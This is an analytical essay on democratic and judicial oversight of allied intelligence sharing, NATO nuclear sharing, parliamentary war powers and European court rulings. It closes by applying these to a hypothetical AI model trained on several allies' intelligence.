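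### Overseers who compare notes

Overseers also cooperate, but the Dutch overseer, CTIVD, points out in its *Joint Statement* (2018) that national oversight covers only one side of an exchange. One overseer said in the EU study, "we always follow one end of the string".

In November 2018 CTIVD and its counterparts in Belgium, Denmark, Norway and Switzerland published a joint statement on their attempt to improve oversight. Each had investigated how its own country's services used information about foreign terrorist fighters, and they then compared methods, best practices and experiences without pooling the secret files. In the statement, they warn of an "oversight gap" when services cooperate across borders and ask for less secrecy between overseers (version from Norway's EOS Committee, 2018).

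Privacy International's *Unregulated intelligence sharing poses substantive risks to human rights* (2018) lists the obstacles the five overseers identified: no specific law let them cooperate across borders, and intelligence services could apply the third-party rule to overseers too. IPCO welcomed the initiative in *Strengthening oversight* (2018) and offered to share its experience. The problem extended beyond these five countries. In 2019 the UN's expert on privacy said some laws effectively prevented overseers in two states from even consulting each other, according to Scoop's *States must bridge privacy gap in intelligence sharing* (2019).

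Overseers from the Five Eyes countries meet at least once a year in the Five Eyes Intelligence Oversight and Review Council (FIORC), whose members include IPCO, NSIRA and the inspectors-general of Australia and New Zealand. FIORC's original charter says it isn't legally binding, and the council has no power to summon an official or demand a file. FIORC's *2025 Annual Meeting of the Five Eyes Intelligence Oversight and Review Council* records that members agreed a revised charter in London that October. British and Australian members also presented a case study on matters that concerned both of them and discussed the legal limits on sharing information abroad. These are steps towards overseeing intelligence sharing at both ends, but the summary describes no joint investigation of a shared operation.

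### What the overseers have said about AI

The London meeting spent part of a day on AI. IPCO described how it gathers information on AI use by the authorities it oversees, and its technical advisers discussed the risks of large language models. New Zealand and Canada outlined their own work. (The Five Eyes warning about AI in June 2026 came from the partners' cybersecurity agencies, as Hengesbaugh, in *Thought for the week*, notes.)

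Australia made an early start with Jessup's *Preliminary Inquiry* (2024), which examined AI use by all six agencies he oversaw as inspector-general. But his office has struggled to find enough staff for its existing work. It had 49 permanent employees in June 2025, fewer than planned, partly because security clearances take so long, according to IGIS's *Annual Report 2024–25* (2025). The office doesn't use AI for oversight, but IGIS (2026) says it has begun to explore possible internal uses. In Canada, NSIRA's *Review of the Use and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in National Security* (2025) was still in progress in December 2025.

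The most informative public findings come from New Zealand. *NZSIS and GCSB use of artificial intelligence*, the inspector-general's June 2026 report (Horsley, 2026), found that the country's two intelligence agencies had been cautious with AI. Neither let AI make decisions or relied on its outputs to make them. They used it for jobs such as sorting large amounts of data for human analysts. But their guidance was scattered across several document systems, and some records didn't describe the risks well enough. New Zealand's intelligence law doesn't mention AI, so whether a use of AI is legal depends on what the agency does with it. For example, an agency needs a warrant for covert surveillance in a private place, but the warrant authorises the intrusion rather than the use of AI.

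Horsley wants the agencies to build in procedures for independent oversight while they are still adopting the technology. Neither his public summary nor FIORC's account of the London meeting mentions AI that one partner supplies to another or trains on another's data. The inspectors could discuss this at FIORC's next meeting, which Horsley's office is due to host in Wellington in December 2026.

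## Case histories of shared forces and weapons

Nuclear weapons are the closest precedent for joint control of a decisive technology. Since the 1950s the United States has kept nuclear weapons in allied countries for the allies' forces to use in a war. Under this arrangement, known as nuclear sharing, the governments had to settle who could fire an American weapon based in another country.

### Two keys for Thor

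In February 1958 Britain agreed to take 60 American Thor missiles, each with a warhead more powerful than a million tons of TNT. Royal Air Force crews operated them from 1959 to 1963. American law kept the warheads in American custody, and the two governments agreed to decide on any launch together.

They built this agreement into the launch controls. A British officer turned one key to launch the missile, and an American officer turned another to arm the warhead. Either officer could prevent a nuclear strike by refusing to turn the key, so each government had a veto that didn't depend on the other keeping its word. The British government had published the agreement and the House of Commons had debated it, but Parliament had no part in a decision to launch.

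When American cruise missiles arrived in Britain in 1983, Margaret Thatcher's government could have had a second key if it had bought the missiles itself. It decided against the expense and relied on an understanding that the two governments would jointly decide whether to use them.

### A lock that only the owner can open

American control was weaker elsewhere in Europe. In late 1960 members of the US Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy toured NATO bases and saw allied fighter-bombers on alert with American bombs already loaded. At one base, the only visible safeguard was an American sentry with a rifle. The committee's warnings helped persuade President Kennedy to order, in June 1962, coded locks (permissive action links) for the nuclear weapons in Europe.

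An allied crew can load and fly the bomb, but nobody can arm it without a code that only the American chain of command can send. The first locks were fairly simple, but later versions can disable the weapon after too many wrong attempts. The kill switches in Forethought's plan for an AI project would instead let the partners stop American hardware.

The committee found the problem because US law required the executive to keep it fully informed about nuclear weapons. Parliaments in the host countries had no comparable right, although their countries provided the aircraft and pilots. The remedy strengthened the American president's control but didn't help those parliaments. Host governments kept their existing veto, which was to order their pilots not to fly.

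### Who can authorise or refuse use

In the early 1960s the US proposed the Multilateral Force, which would have been much closer to a joint authority. Several countries would have jointly owned a fleet of 25 ships carrying 200 nuclear missiles, with sailors from different countries serving on each ship. The allies never agreed on who would control the missiles, the US wanted to keep a veto, and the plan had been abandoned by the mid-1960s.

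NATO set up the Nuclear Planning Group in December 1966. Defence ministers from every member except France discuss nuclear policy there and decide by consensus. The group commands no weapons. Independent researchers have estimated that about 100 American nuclear bombs remain in Belgium, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands and Turkey. NATO says a mission with these bombs would need the group's explicit political approval and the US president's authorisation.

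| | Can it authorise use? | What its refusal stops |
|---|---|---|
| US president | Yes | Every American nuclear weapon |
| Host government | No | Missions by its own pilots and aircraft |
| Other members of the planning group | Only together, as political approval | NATO's approval, but not an American decision to act alone |
| Host parliament | No | Nothing on the day; beforehand, it can refuse money for aircraft or bring down the government |

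NATO's Nuclear Planning Group gives allies influence over nuclear doctrine and some advance notice of US thinking. In a crisis, it might have very little time to confer. NATO's 1962 guidelines promised consultation before any use of nuclear weapons, but only if time and circumstances allowed.

### What host parliaments know

NATO governments generally neither confirm nor deny that particular bases hold nuclear weapons, and the bilateral agreements for stationing them are secret. Members of parliament have learned most of what they know about the deployments from leaks, retired politicians, American archives and researchers.

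Denmark is probably the worst case of a parliament not knowing what its government had allowed. From 1957, Denmark's public policy was to allow no nuclear weapons on its territory in peacetime. That November the American ambassador asked whether the government wanted to be told if the US stored some in Greenland. The prime minister, H.C. Hansen, replied in a secret note that he had no comment, and Washington took this as consent. The US kept nuclear weapons in Greenland at various times until 1965. The Danish parliament didn't find out about the note until 1995. Hansen had let an ally do what his own public policy ruled out, much as Moravcsik's theory of executive cartels would predict.

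In 2013 Ruud Lubbers, a former Dutch prime minister, said there were still 22 American nuclear bombs at Volkel air base. In 2019 a draft report for the NATO Parliamentary Assembly named six bases where such bombs were stored. A Belgian newspaper published the passage, and the final version left the list out. The report's author, a Canadian senator, said he had used only public sources.

Parliaments can still vote on the arrangement without official facts. In March 2010 the Bundestag, the German parliament, called on the government to press for the removal of American nuclear weapons, but the weapons stayed. Belgium's lower house narrowly rejected a similar call in January 2020, by 74 votes to 66. Parliaments have more power through budgets than through resolutions. The bombs need aircraft that can carry them, and the German government could not buy 35 American F-35s for this role without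 the approval of the Bundestag's budget committee, which the committee gave in December 2022.

### The double democratic deficit

Born and Hänggi (2005) describe a wider version of this problem in *The Use of Force under International Auspices*. They call it the "double democratic deficit", which is also the title of a 2004 book. The first deficit is that when governments decide jointly to use force, each national parliament can no longer see the whole decision, because it can question only its own ministers. The second is that no international parliament gains the power that national parliaments lose.

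NATO's intervention in Kosovo shows how a decision can escape parliamentary control. Between autumn 1998 and 1999, the allies had to decide whether to act, who would take part, what would trigger an attack, what each state would supply, who would choose targets and how to combine bombing with diplomacy. Born and Hänggi point out that the allies did not decide all this at a single moment. A parliament that votes once may therefore approve an operation before governments settle its most important details in private.

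Legal powers are also of little use to a parliament that can't evaluate what it hears. In the 16 countries that Born and Hänggi compared, the staff of defence committees ranged from one person in Norway to 50 in the US Senate. The annual budget of Hungary's committee was €4,000, while the Senate's was €5.8 million. These figures are more than 20 years old, but a committee with one employee would have had trouble checking a radar contract, and a machine-learning model is harder to check.

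The NATO Parliamentary Assembly, founded in 1955, is the closest thing NATO has to a parliament. National parliaments send delegations to it in proportion to their parties. It debates, publishes reports and adopts recommendations, but it has no vote on NATO's decisions and controls no money except its own budget. Born and Hänggi think it is mainly useful for building consensus and expertise that members take home. A Dutch member can also compare what her minister told her with what a Danish minister told a Danish colleague. The leaked list of nuclear bases suggests that even an assembly without formal powers can sometimes bring a subject into public discussion.

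Looser coalitions don't have even this. Born and Hänggi write that the leading contributor to an ad hoc coalition usually sets the mandate, and smaller members have little room to negotiate. Oversight then depends heavily on the leading state's parliament. An AI partnership that relies on American models and has no assembly would depend on Congress in the same way, so weak oversight by Congress would be a problem for every member.

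### How many parliaments lost their vote?

Parliaments differ widely in their power over military missions. *Parliamentary War Powers Around the World, 1989–2004* (Wagner, Peters and Glahn, 2010) presents ParlCon, a dataset of these powers in 49 established democracies. It includes a country only in years when it scored 9 or 10 on Polity, a common scale of democracy that runs from −10 to 10. This gives 616 country-years of data.

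The study coded a country as having a parliamentary veto if the government needed parliament's approval before sending troops abroad. Minor exceptions, such as Ireland's for missions of up to 12 soldiers, didn't change the coding, but a major exception did. For example, a country that let its government join any NATO operation without a vote was coded as having no veto, even if parliament still voted on other missions.

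In *External Threat and Democratic Institutions*, Peters and Wagner (2010) found that parliaments had a veto in 209 of the 616 country-years and no veto in 356, while 51 were inconclusive. Twenty-one countries had a veto at some point. The rules rarely changed, but when they did, parliaments usually lost power. Bulgaria, the Czech Republic, Hungary and Slovakia all abolished or weakened the vote, and Wagner and colleagues link all four changes to NATO accession. Only Cyprus, which isn't in NATO, gave its parliament more power.

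Hungary's parliament lost some of its control over sending troops abroad after pressure from NATO. The constitution used to require a two-thirds majority in parliament for these deployments, so governments normally needed opposition votes. Born and Hänggi report that domestic quarrels sometimes swayed these votes more than the merits of the mission did. In November 2003, Hungary moved decisions on NATO missions to the government. Parliament kept its two-thirds vote on missions by the EU, the UN and ad hoc coalitions.

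Hungary and the Czech Republic joined NATO in 1999, before they changed their rules, so "when joining NATO" is slightly misleading. They didn't give up the vote to get in. The pressure to change the rules came at least partly from taking part in multinational forces as members. These cases still support the prediction that cooperation reduces parliaments' power, but four countries from one region in a few years are a small sample.

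### Threat, tradition or NATO

Peters and Wagner think external threat is the main reason some parliaments have a veto and others don't, because a government that might have to fight at short notice is less likely to accept one. In 1999 countries with a parliamentary veto spent an average of 1.6% of GDP on defence, while those without one spent 2.7%, or 2.4% if Israel, by far the biggest spender, is left out. In the years for which they report results, each extra percentage point of GDP spent on defence was associated with a fall of at least 70% in the odds that parliament had a veto.

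British tradition was the other clear influence. In Britain the decision to use force historically belonged to the crown and passed to ministers, and many Commonwealth countries inherited this rule. Whether a country had a presidential or parliamentary system made no consistent difference. Past military failure may matter, but the evidence conflicts. The English-language paper finds no significant effect, while Peters and Wagner's *Parlamentsvorbehalt oder Exekutivprivileg?* finds that both past experience of war and threat mattered. Germany, which started and lost the Second World War, is such an extreme case that it can distort the average.

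NATO membership and accession had no significant effect in the statistical tests, even though Peters and Wagner attributed all four losses of a parliamentary veto to accession in their case studies. Both findings can be true, because older members vary too widely for membership alone to predict whether a parliament has a veto, and five changes in 49 countries provide little data for a test. Threat probably explains the long-standing differences between countries better than it explains those changes. Joining NATO should have made central European countries safer, so under the threat theory there was less reason for their parliaments to lose the veto.

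Another weakness is that experts disagree about which parliaments have a veto. Born and Hänggi list Norway among the countries where parliament must approve missions in advance, but ParlCon does not. The answer depends largely on whether a custom that governments usually follow counts as a right.

The data also end in 2004, before Spain gave its parliament a vote on missions in 2005 and France began requiring parliamentary approval in 2008 to continue a mission beyond four months. *Introducing the parliamentary deployment votes database* (Ostermann and Wagner, 2024) covers later years but measures something different. It contains 1,022 votes on military missions in 21 countries between 1990 and 2019. The number of votes rose in the 1990s and then stayed at roughly 40 to 50 a year. Support for missions increased over time, and was lowest on the radical left and highest among liberal, conservative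 and Christian democratic parties.

Parliaments still vote on wars. But a database of votes leaves out missions on which a government avoided one, and growing support in the recorded votes could mean that governments chose better missions, that they sought approval only when they expected to get it, or that parliaments became less critical.

### Why one refusal can ground a whole unit

A national veto causes few problems if each country sends a separate battalion, because the others can go without the missing one. A veto causes far more problems if allies divide the work, so that one supplies the radar crews, another the transport aircraft and a third the field hospital.

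If a unit needs contributions from ten countries, and each parliament independently has a 95% chance of approving a mission, all ten will approve only about 60% of the time. Real parliaments influence each other, so the figure is only an illustration, but it shows why planners worry about parliamentary vetoes even though governments almost never lose these votes. Planners can keep spare crews, which is expensive, or press member countries to promise their contributions in advance.

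This pressure was strong in Germany, where the Federal Constitutional Court had ruled in 1994 that armed missions abroad need the Bundestag's approval. Wagner (2017), in *The Bundestag as a Champion of Parliamentary Control of Military Missions*, notes that the ruling calmed a heated argument over whether to send troops abroad at all. A veto can therefore make missions easier to accept at home. But allies wondered whether Germany would let its soldiers in shared units deploy.

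During NATO's Libya operation in 2011, Germany withdrew its crews from the alliance's AWACS radar aircraft, and NATO flew the missions with other crews. This was the allies' best-known grievance, but it had little to do with parliament. The German government had decided to stay out of the operation and never asked the Bundestag to approve taking part. By 2015 the Bundestag had never refused a government request to send troops, so weakening its veto would not have solved the problem.

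### The Rühe Commission

In March 2014 the Bundestag set up a commission, led by former defence minister Volker Rühe, to find out how to protect its rights as allied forces became more integrated. The Left Party and the Greens, then the only opposition parties in the Bundestag, refused to appoint members, so only 12 of the 16 seats were filled, and the governing parties chose all 12 members. That made it harder to present the result as parliament's own view of its rights.

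The German Bundestag's *Final Report by the Commission* (2015) focuses on what it calls multilateral composite military capabilities, in which allies divide the work so closely that removing one part damages the whole. Its examples include AWACS and NATO's command structure and rapid-response force. The commission saw no affordable alternative to such forces. It also argued that states whose armies depend on each other can't easily go to war with each other, which is close to the case for mutual restraint.

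It proposed keeping the Bundestag's vote on armed missions while making the result more predictable. Each year the government would report to the Bundestag on the shared units that depend on Germany, and it would give early notice of new ones. Members of parliament would then know before a crisis what Germany had promised, and the government would have publicly committed itself. The reports would not bind the Bundestag, but a member who had accepted the promise every year might find it awkward to vote against keeping it.

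Other proposals would have reduced the number of votes or the detail in them:

- Germans who work in NATO or EU headquarters would not need a mandate unless they were in an area of armed conflict or personally operated weapons used there.
- The law would presume that certain missions, such as training and medical care, don't involve combat.
- Mandates could give the government more freedom over troop numbers, areas and equipment.

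The commission also wanted parliament to get more information, including an evaluation after every mission. Two committees would be told the aims and results of secret special-forces operations once they were over, but not operational details or anything that would breach allies' secrecy. The commission encouraged contact between members of allied parliaments but did not propose giving them power to act together.

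Critics wanted to go in the opposite direction. IMI, a German anti-militarist group, suggested that other European countries adopt votes like Germany's, although it didn't expect this to solve everything. Such votes would make control more equal across the alliance but also make a refusal more likely. In January 2016 the governing parties put most of the commission's ideas into a bill, the Deutscher Bundestag's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Fortentwicklung der parlamentarischen Beteiligung* (2016). The Bundestag did not pass it before its term ended in 2017.

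### From bombs and crews to software

When a model's owner runs it for allies, power is divided much as it is in nuclear sharing. The owner can withdraw the model and the ally can ignore it, as in the hypothetical case of the three allies, but no parliament can do either. Governments could also keep the terms of access as secret as the terms for sharing nuclear bombs.

Two-key control is much harder to copy. A launch officer might turn a key once in a career, if ever. Someone approving every answer from a targeting model would face requests all day, and would soon approve them by habit or hand the job to software. A second key could still work for rare decisions, such as connecting the model to a new weapon or releasing its weights. For routine use, partners would have to agree on rules in advance and check afterwards whether the system had followed them.

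Countries could face more pressure not to use their vetoes when the shared system relies on AI. If one country withdraws its radar feed, the shared picture of the battlefield may have a gap that replacement crews can't fill. Withdrawing data may also protect a country less than withdrawing people does. Germany could bring its AWACS crews home, but a country that stops supplying data can't easily remove what a model has already learned from it.

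Votes on deployments are poorly suited to AI because they depend on soldiers going somewhere, and a model can help choose targets from a data centre at home. Under the Rühe Commission's rule for headquarters, a German officer in Belgium who used such a model might not need a mandate, because she would be far from the fighting and wouldn't fire the weapon herself. Parliament may also miss AI when it votes on budgets. A purchase of 35 fighter jets is hard to overlook, but an update to software that parliament has already paid for may need no new money.

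The commission's annual report would be easier to adapt. A government could list the shared systems it relies on, say what it has promised its partners, and ask parliament to renew permission for each type of use every year. Overseers could also measure how often a frequently used system goes wrong, which they can't do with nuclear weapons. A system that runs once an hour produces 8,760 results a year, which is enough to measure its error rate if the partners keep the logs and let overseers read them.

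## What courts have ruled on shared intelligence and shared bases

People can sue governments that refuse to explain what they do with their allies. European judges decided five such cases about shared intelligence between 2014 and 2021, and two about shared forces and bases, in 2008 and 2025. None was about AI, but several dealt with questions that a shared model would raise, such as who may inspect material that an ally supplied.

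### Secret rules in Britain

Edward Snowden's leaks revealed two NSA programmes: Prism, which collects data from American internet companies, and Upstream, which taps internet cables. GCHQ needed a warrant to intercept messages itself. Liberty, Privacy International, Amnesty International and other groups complained to the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, which hears cases against Britain's intelligence agencies, that no public law limited what GCHQ could get from the Americans.

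The main question was whether people could find out the rules. Under the European Convention on Human Rights, a government may interfere with privacy (Article 8) or free expression (Article 10) only if the law allows it and people can tell roughly what the law permits. The government would neither confirm nor deny that GCHQ had any of the groups' messages, so the tribunal assumed that it might have them. It then held a closed hearing, without the groups or their lawyers, to examine the agencies' internal rules.

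After that hearing, the government agreed to publish a short summary. GCHQ could ask a foreign government for communications if it had a British warrant for them but couldn't get them itself. Without a warrant, it could ask only in exceptional cases, and never to deliberately get around British law.

The outcome depended on this summary. In *Liberty/Privacy No 1* (2014), the Investigatory Powers Tribunal accepted the rules as lawful, with one possible exception. Brick Court Chambers (2015), whose barrister Martin Chamberlain assisted the tribunal, notes that it did so only because it took the new disclosures into account. In its February *Order* (2015), the tribunal therefore declared that the sharing had been unlawful before the disclosures and was lawful after them.

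The Investigatory Powers Tribunal's ruling on intelligence sharing between GCHQ and the NSA was its first against the UK's intelligence agencies in 15 years, according to Privacy International's *GCHQ-NSA intelligence sharing unlawful, says UK surveillance tribunal*. But GCHQ could continue sharing intelligence under the same rules, and Simonsen (2015), in *The Investigatory Powers Tribunal and the rule of law*, called the ruling a hollow victory. The government had repaired its legal position during the case by publishing a text it had written itself. Still, the public learned of rules it would probably not have seen without the leaks and the lawsuit.

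### Asking an ally for intelligence, and sending it

Some of the same groups then went to the European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg, whose 2021 ruling in *Big Brother Watch and Others v. the United Kingdom* is the leading judgment on receiving intelligence from an ally. All 17 judges found that Britain's own bulk interception, in which GCHQ collected huge amounts of traffic and searched it afterwards, lacked proper safeguards. But the court accepted Britain's rules for receiving intelligence from foreign services by 12 votes to 5.

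The judges considered only intercepts that Britain had requested. They treated Britain as responsible for requesting, storing, searching and using the messages, but not for how the NSA had collected them, because Britain didn't control the NSA. The law had to say when GCHQ could make a request, and stop it from using an ally to get around limits at home. The material then needed the same protection as GCHQ's own intercepts, under independent supervision. The judges thought Britain met these requirements, partly because it had by then put the rules from the Liberty case into an official code.

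*Joint Partly Dissenting Opinion of Judges Lemmens, Vehabović, Ranzoni and Bošnjak* (2021), written by four of the five dissenters, disagreed with only this part of the judgment. The four judges wanted requests to allies to require independent approval in advance, as the court now required for a state's own bulk interception. Their objection matters more as an alliance gets closer, because a service that can get most of what it wants from a partner has less need for warrants of its own.

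On the same day, the European Court of Human Rights decided *Centrum för rättvisa v. Sweden* (2021), a case about sending intelligence abroad. Centrum för rättvisa, a foundation that represents people in disputes with the Swedish state, feared that Sweden's signals intelligence agency, the FRA, might intercept its emails and calls. The judges ruled for the foundation by 15 votes to 2. They found that Swedish law had no clear rule on destroying intercepts that contained no personal data, provided no effective review afterwards, and didn't require the FRA to consider people's privacy before sending intelligence to foreign partners.

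The government had replied that the FRA shared only with trusted partners and that an inspectorate monitored it. The foundation answered that inspectors can't check compliance with a requirement that doesn't exist. The judges required the sender to satisfy itself that the partner has safeguards against abuse, but they didn't require the partner to protect the data exactly as Sweden would or to give a promise before every transfer.

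Sweden changed its law in 2024. It added a duty to consider privacy before transfers and a system of independent review, according to the Council of Europe's *Sweden Committee of Ministers ends its supervision of a case concerning shortcomings*. The judgment on receiving intelligence led to much less change, since Britain had won that part of its case.

Together, the two judgments cover both sides of an intelligence exchange only if both countries belong to the convention. If the partner is the NSA, the Strasbourg court can examine what Sweden sends or what Britain requests, but not how the NSA collected its material or what it does with the material Sweden sends.

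### Two German rulings on who may look

Germany's foreign intelligence service, the BND, used to search intercepted traffic for the NSA. The Americans supplied lists of selectors (search terms such as phone numbers and email addresses). German media reported that the targets included officials and companies in Germany and elsewhere in Europe, according to the Associated Press's *Top German court rejects lawmakers' request for NSA targets* (2016). The Bundestag's committee of inquiry asked for the lists. The government refused to hand them over without American consent and instead let a retired federal judge read them and report to the committee.

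The two opposition parties, the Left and the Greens, sued. The Federal Constitutional Court (2016) agreed that the committee's right to evidence covered the lists in principle, but it ruled for the government for three reasons:

- Germany had promised the US confidentiality, so the lists weren't the government's to disclose freely.
- The government could reasonably expect that disclosure would damage its services' ability to work with partners.
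- It had answered the committee's questions by other means, as precisely as it could without revealing the secrets themselves.

The Federal Constitutional Court also accepted that the US had already reacted to events in Germany and had warned of further consequences if the committee received the lists. This reasoning gives the stronger ally some influence over the outcome, because the more it threatens, the stronger the case for secrecy becomes. Von Achenbach and Nešković (2016), in *Selektoren-Urteil des BVerfG*, argued that the judges had weakened parliament.

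Four years later the same court seemed to decide the opposite. Reporters Without Borders and several journalists had challenged the law under which the BND monitored foreigners abroad. The Federal Constitutional Court's *Judgment of the First Senate of 19 May 2020* (2020) held that Germany's constitution protects those foreigners too, and that the law was unconstitutional. It required independent overseers with their own budget, staff and procedures, and said that the third-party rule must not obstruct their work. A former chair of one oversight body and the data protection commissioner had told the court that secrecy agreements with partners were already restricting them.

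The two decisions are compatible because they concern different kinds of oversight. A committee of inquiry consists of politicians, works partly in public and investigates for political purposes, so a partner may reasonably fear that its secrets will leak. The overseers in the 2020 case work in secret and check whether surveillance is legal. They also stand in for a court, since people who don't know that the BND is reading their messages can't sue. If the third-party rule also kept information from these overseers, no independent body would be able to check whether that surveillance was legal.

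The Federal Constitutional Court's 2016 decision depends partly on the committee having received other information about the cooperation, which meant that refusing the lists didn't create an area free from all oversight. Timing also matters, because in 2016 the government had already promised the Americans secrecy, whereas the 2020 judgment was about a new law, and Germany could negotiate future agreements to fit it.

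The court gave the Bundestag until the end of 2021 to replace the old law, according to PBS's *German court nixes law allowing foreign telecom monitoring*. The Bundestag passed a new law in spring 2021, and it took effect in January 2022. The law created the Independent Control Council, where six judges from Germany's highest courts check whether planned surveillance is legal, usually before it starts. Other staff carry out further inspections. Strict secrecy rules bind all of them, which should make it easier to persuade partners that the council isn't a "third party", but a German law can't force the NSA to accept that. The council was set up to oversee the BND, so it wouldn't automatically oversee a model that the armed forces share with allies.

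### A radar crew over Turkey

In early 2003, as the US prepared to invade Iraq, NATO sent AWACS radar aircraft to watch Turkish airspace in case Iraq attacked. Germans served in the crews. The German government called the flights routine and didn't ask the Bundestag to approve them. The FDP, a liberal opposition party, asked the Federal Constitutional Court for an emergency order. It argued that nobody could realistically keep these flights separate from the air war over Iraq. The court refused because it applies especially strict standards to emergency requests that affect foreign policy.

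The Federal Constitutional Court reached a final decision five years later, in its *Judgment of the Second Senate of 7 May 2008* (2008), and this time the FDP won. The court held that the Bundestag must approve a deployment if the circumstances create a "concrete expectation" that German soldiers will be involved in armed conflict. The crews only had to watch, but their radar was part of an air defence system that might have had to shoot down Iraqi aircraft. The judges also said that courts could fully review whether a deployment meets this condition, so a government can't avoid a vote by calling a mission routine.

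The judgment came five years after the flights had ended, but it affected later missions. When the German government wanted to send AWACS crews over Afghanistan in 2009, it asked the Bundestag first.

### A relay station at Ramstein

The American air base at Ramstein, Germany, has a satellite relay station that passes signals between drones abroad and their pilots in the US. American forces told Germany's defence ministry about the station in 2010 and 2011, and Germany had no objection, according to *Drohneneinsatz Ramstein* (Frau and Brunner, 2026). In August 2012 an American drone killed two members of a family in the Yemeni village of Khashamer. Relatives sued the German government in 2014 to make it stop the US from using Ramstein for strikes in Yemen.

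They lost in the first court, but in 2019 a higher court in Münster partly agreed with them. It ordered the government to make sure the US used the base for such strikes only in line with international law (GPIL, *Federal Administrative Court rules that the United States may continue to use*, 2021). The Federal Administrative Court overturned that order in 2020.

In July 2025 the Constitutional Court ruled against the family too, but it agreed with them that Germany can have a duty to protect foreigners in other countries, even from an ally. For the duty to apply, the danger must have a sufficient connection to the German state, which requires a specific contribution of some weight, and there must be a serious risk that the ally will systematically violate the international rules that protect life.

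Reports differ on whether the family met the first condition. Frau and Brunner understand the judges to have found a sufficient connection, because the relay station plays a central role and the signals didn't pass through it by chance. Osna.fm's *Germany Dismisses Key Drone Surveillance Legal Challenge* (2025) says the judges left Germany's responsibility open. The second condition decided the case. Past violations can count as evidence but aren't enough by themselves, and judges must give considerable weight to the German government's view of the law if that view is defensible. The judges found the American interpretation of the law defensible as well.

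The German government said the United States had repeatedly assured it that nobody would launch, control or command drone missions from Germany, according to *Top German Court Allows US Air Base Facility to Support Drone Attacks* (2025). Andreas Schüller, a lawyer at the human rights group ECCHR, which supported the family, replied that all data to and from the drones passes through Ramstein. Both statements could be true, since a pilot in Nevada can command a drone through a relay in Germany. The assurance therefore does little to show how much the strikes depend on the base.

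Verfassungsblog's *Keine Sache der Exekutive* (2025) criticised the court for not reviewing the government's view of international law more thoroughly. Judges fully review whether German soldiers need a mandate from parliament, as in the AWACS case, but they give the government much more room when the question is whether an ally breaks the law.

### Who gets a hearing

A strong legal argument is useless to people whom the court won't hear, and courts treat very similar claimants differently.

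| Who sued | Court | Did it decide the main issue? |
|---|---|---|
| Groups that couldn't prove anyone was spying on them | UK tribunal, 2014–15; Strasbourg, 2021 | Yes |
| Similar groups, including Amnesty International's American branch | US Supreme Court, 2013 | No, they couldn't show that harm was "certainly impending" |
| Relatives of the people killed in Khashamer | German Constitutional Court, 2025 | Yes, and they lost |
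| The same victims' family | US appeals court in Washington, 2017 | No, it left the matter to Congress and the president |
| Opposition parties that wanted the NSA lists | German Constitutional Court, 2016 | Yes, and they lost |
| A German oversight body that wanted the same lists | German Constitutional Court, 2016 | No |

Germany's Federal Constitutional Court has limited who can bring disputes between state institutions. In its *Beschluss des Zweiten Senats vom 20. September 2016* (2016), it held that the G 10 Commission, the oversight body that approves surveillance affecting communications in Germany, couldn't bring such a dispute because it wasn't one of the bodies entitled to do so. Under the court's *Order of 13 October 2016* (2016), a minority on a committee of inquiry can sue only if it represents a minority in the Bundestag big enough to set up such a committee, normally a quarter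 of the members. Parliamentary groups can still sue on the Bundestag's behalf, as the Left and the Greens did.

Cases have been hardest to bring in American courts. In Clapper v. Amnesty International USA, the Supreme Court rejected a challenge to US surveillance in 2013, just over three months before Snowden's leaks, when the groups suing had little evidence that they were being monitored. Maher Arar, whom the US had deported to Syria, sued American officials. In 2009 an appeals court in New York dismissed his claim and said Congress should decide whether people in his position could get damages.

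British judges also avoid some of these cases. In 2014 the Court of Appeal refused to hear a Pakistani man's claim that GCHQ was helping the US with drone strikes, because it would have had to pass judgment on American conduct. In Canada, a court got around the problem of standing because the security service needed its approval for warrants, so no victim had to sue. In 2013, after noticing a remark in an overseer's published report, a Federal Court judge found that the service had obtained warrants from him without saying that it would ask Five Eyes partners to help intercept the communications of Canadians abroad.

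Germany has since become stricter about such claims too. In February 2026 the Constitutional Court ruled that a man from Gaza, whose wife and daughter were killed in Israeli attacks, had no standing to challenge German exports of tank parts to Israel. The judges thought Germany's export laws already provided a general framework of protection. Völkerrechtsblog's *Discretion Without Limits* (2026), written by two lawyers from ECCHR, which supported his case, objects that a law doesn't protect anyone if the government ignores it. A state that supplies part of an AI system might likewise cite its own licensing rules in its defence.

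### A model with no single originator

What follows is analysis, not law. No court is known to have ruled on an AI model that several allied services trained together.

The seven rulings suggest three rules for a shared AI model. First, judges will examine what their own government did when it sent or requested data, deployed soldiers or hosted a base, but mostly won't examine the ally's conduct. Second, governments can keep partners' secrets from some people, but an independent body must be able to check them. Third, governments must have public rules for what they exchange, although judges may not look closely at whether the rules work. Only the Strasbourg rulings apply across Europe, and none of the seven binds the US, Canada, Australia or Japan.

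In the invented case of the three allies, suppose that Corvia's model was trained on intercepts from Ardal, drone video from Belmark and files from Corvia's own service, and that all three countries have the same rules as Sweden, Britain and Germany. A Belmark officer asks about a truck, and the model gives an 80% probability that it is a drone launcher.

The Swedish ruling applies fairly easily when Ardal hands over its intercepts. Ardal decides to share them at a definite time, so it can first remove people's names and check how Corvia will protect the rest. Deleting messages later is harder. If Ardal discovers that it collected 10,000 of them illegally, Corvia can delete its copies, but the model may already have learned from them. Reliably removing what it learned may require retraining it without those messages. If the model can repeat messages word for word, a court would have good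 reason to treat it as another copy. If the messages only slightly changed its estimates, it is much less clear whether the model counts as a copy.

It's also uncertain whether the officer's question counts as a request for intelligence. If the model quotes an Ardal intercept in its answer, the question probably does count, and the rules from the British case apply. If the model gives only a probability, a government could argue that the answer is analysis and not an intercept. But the rules are also meant to stop services from using an ally to avoid their own law. If Belmark's police would need a warrant to read a resident's messages, an answer based on those messages could have the same effect as reading them. A treaty could avoid this dispute by applying the asking country's warrant rules to every question about an identifiable person.

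Originator control causes the most trouble, because it requires somebody to give consent. There are at least three ways to decide whose consent counts:

- Every service that supplied training data is an originator. Any of them could then block the release of any answer, even if its own data made no difference.
- Corvia is the only originator, because its model produced the answer. That is simpler, but Ardal loses control of what its intercepts reveal, and Belmark's parliament depends on one foreign government.
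- Nobody is the originator. Belmark's government could then no longer claim that the answer belongs to an ally, which was one of the three reasons why the German committee lost in 2016.

Intelligence services will probably prefer the first option, since it protects all of them. The model's design could make the choice less important. Partners can keep their intelligence in separate databases that the model searches for each question, instead of training the model on it. The system can then list the documents it used, with the originator and marking of each. The list wouldn't explain every answer, because the model would still rely on what it had learned in training, but overseers would at least know whom to ask about the documents.

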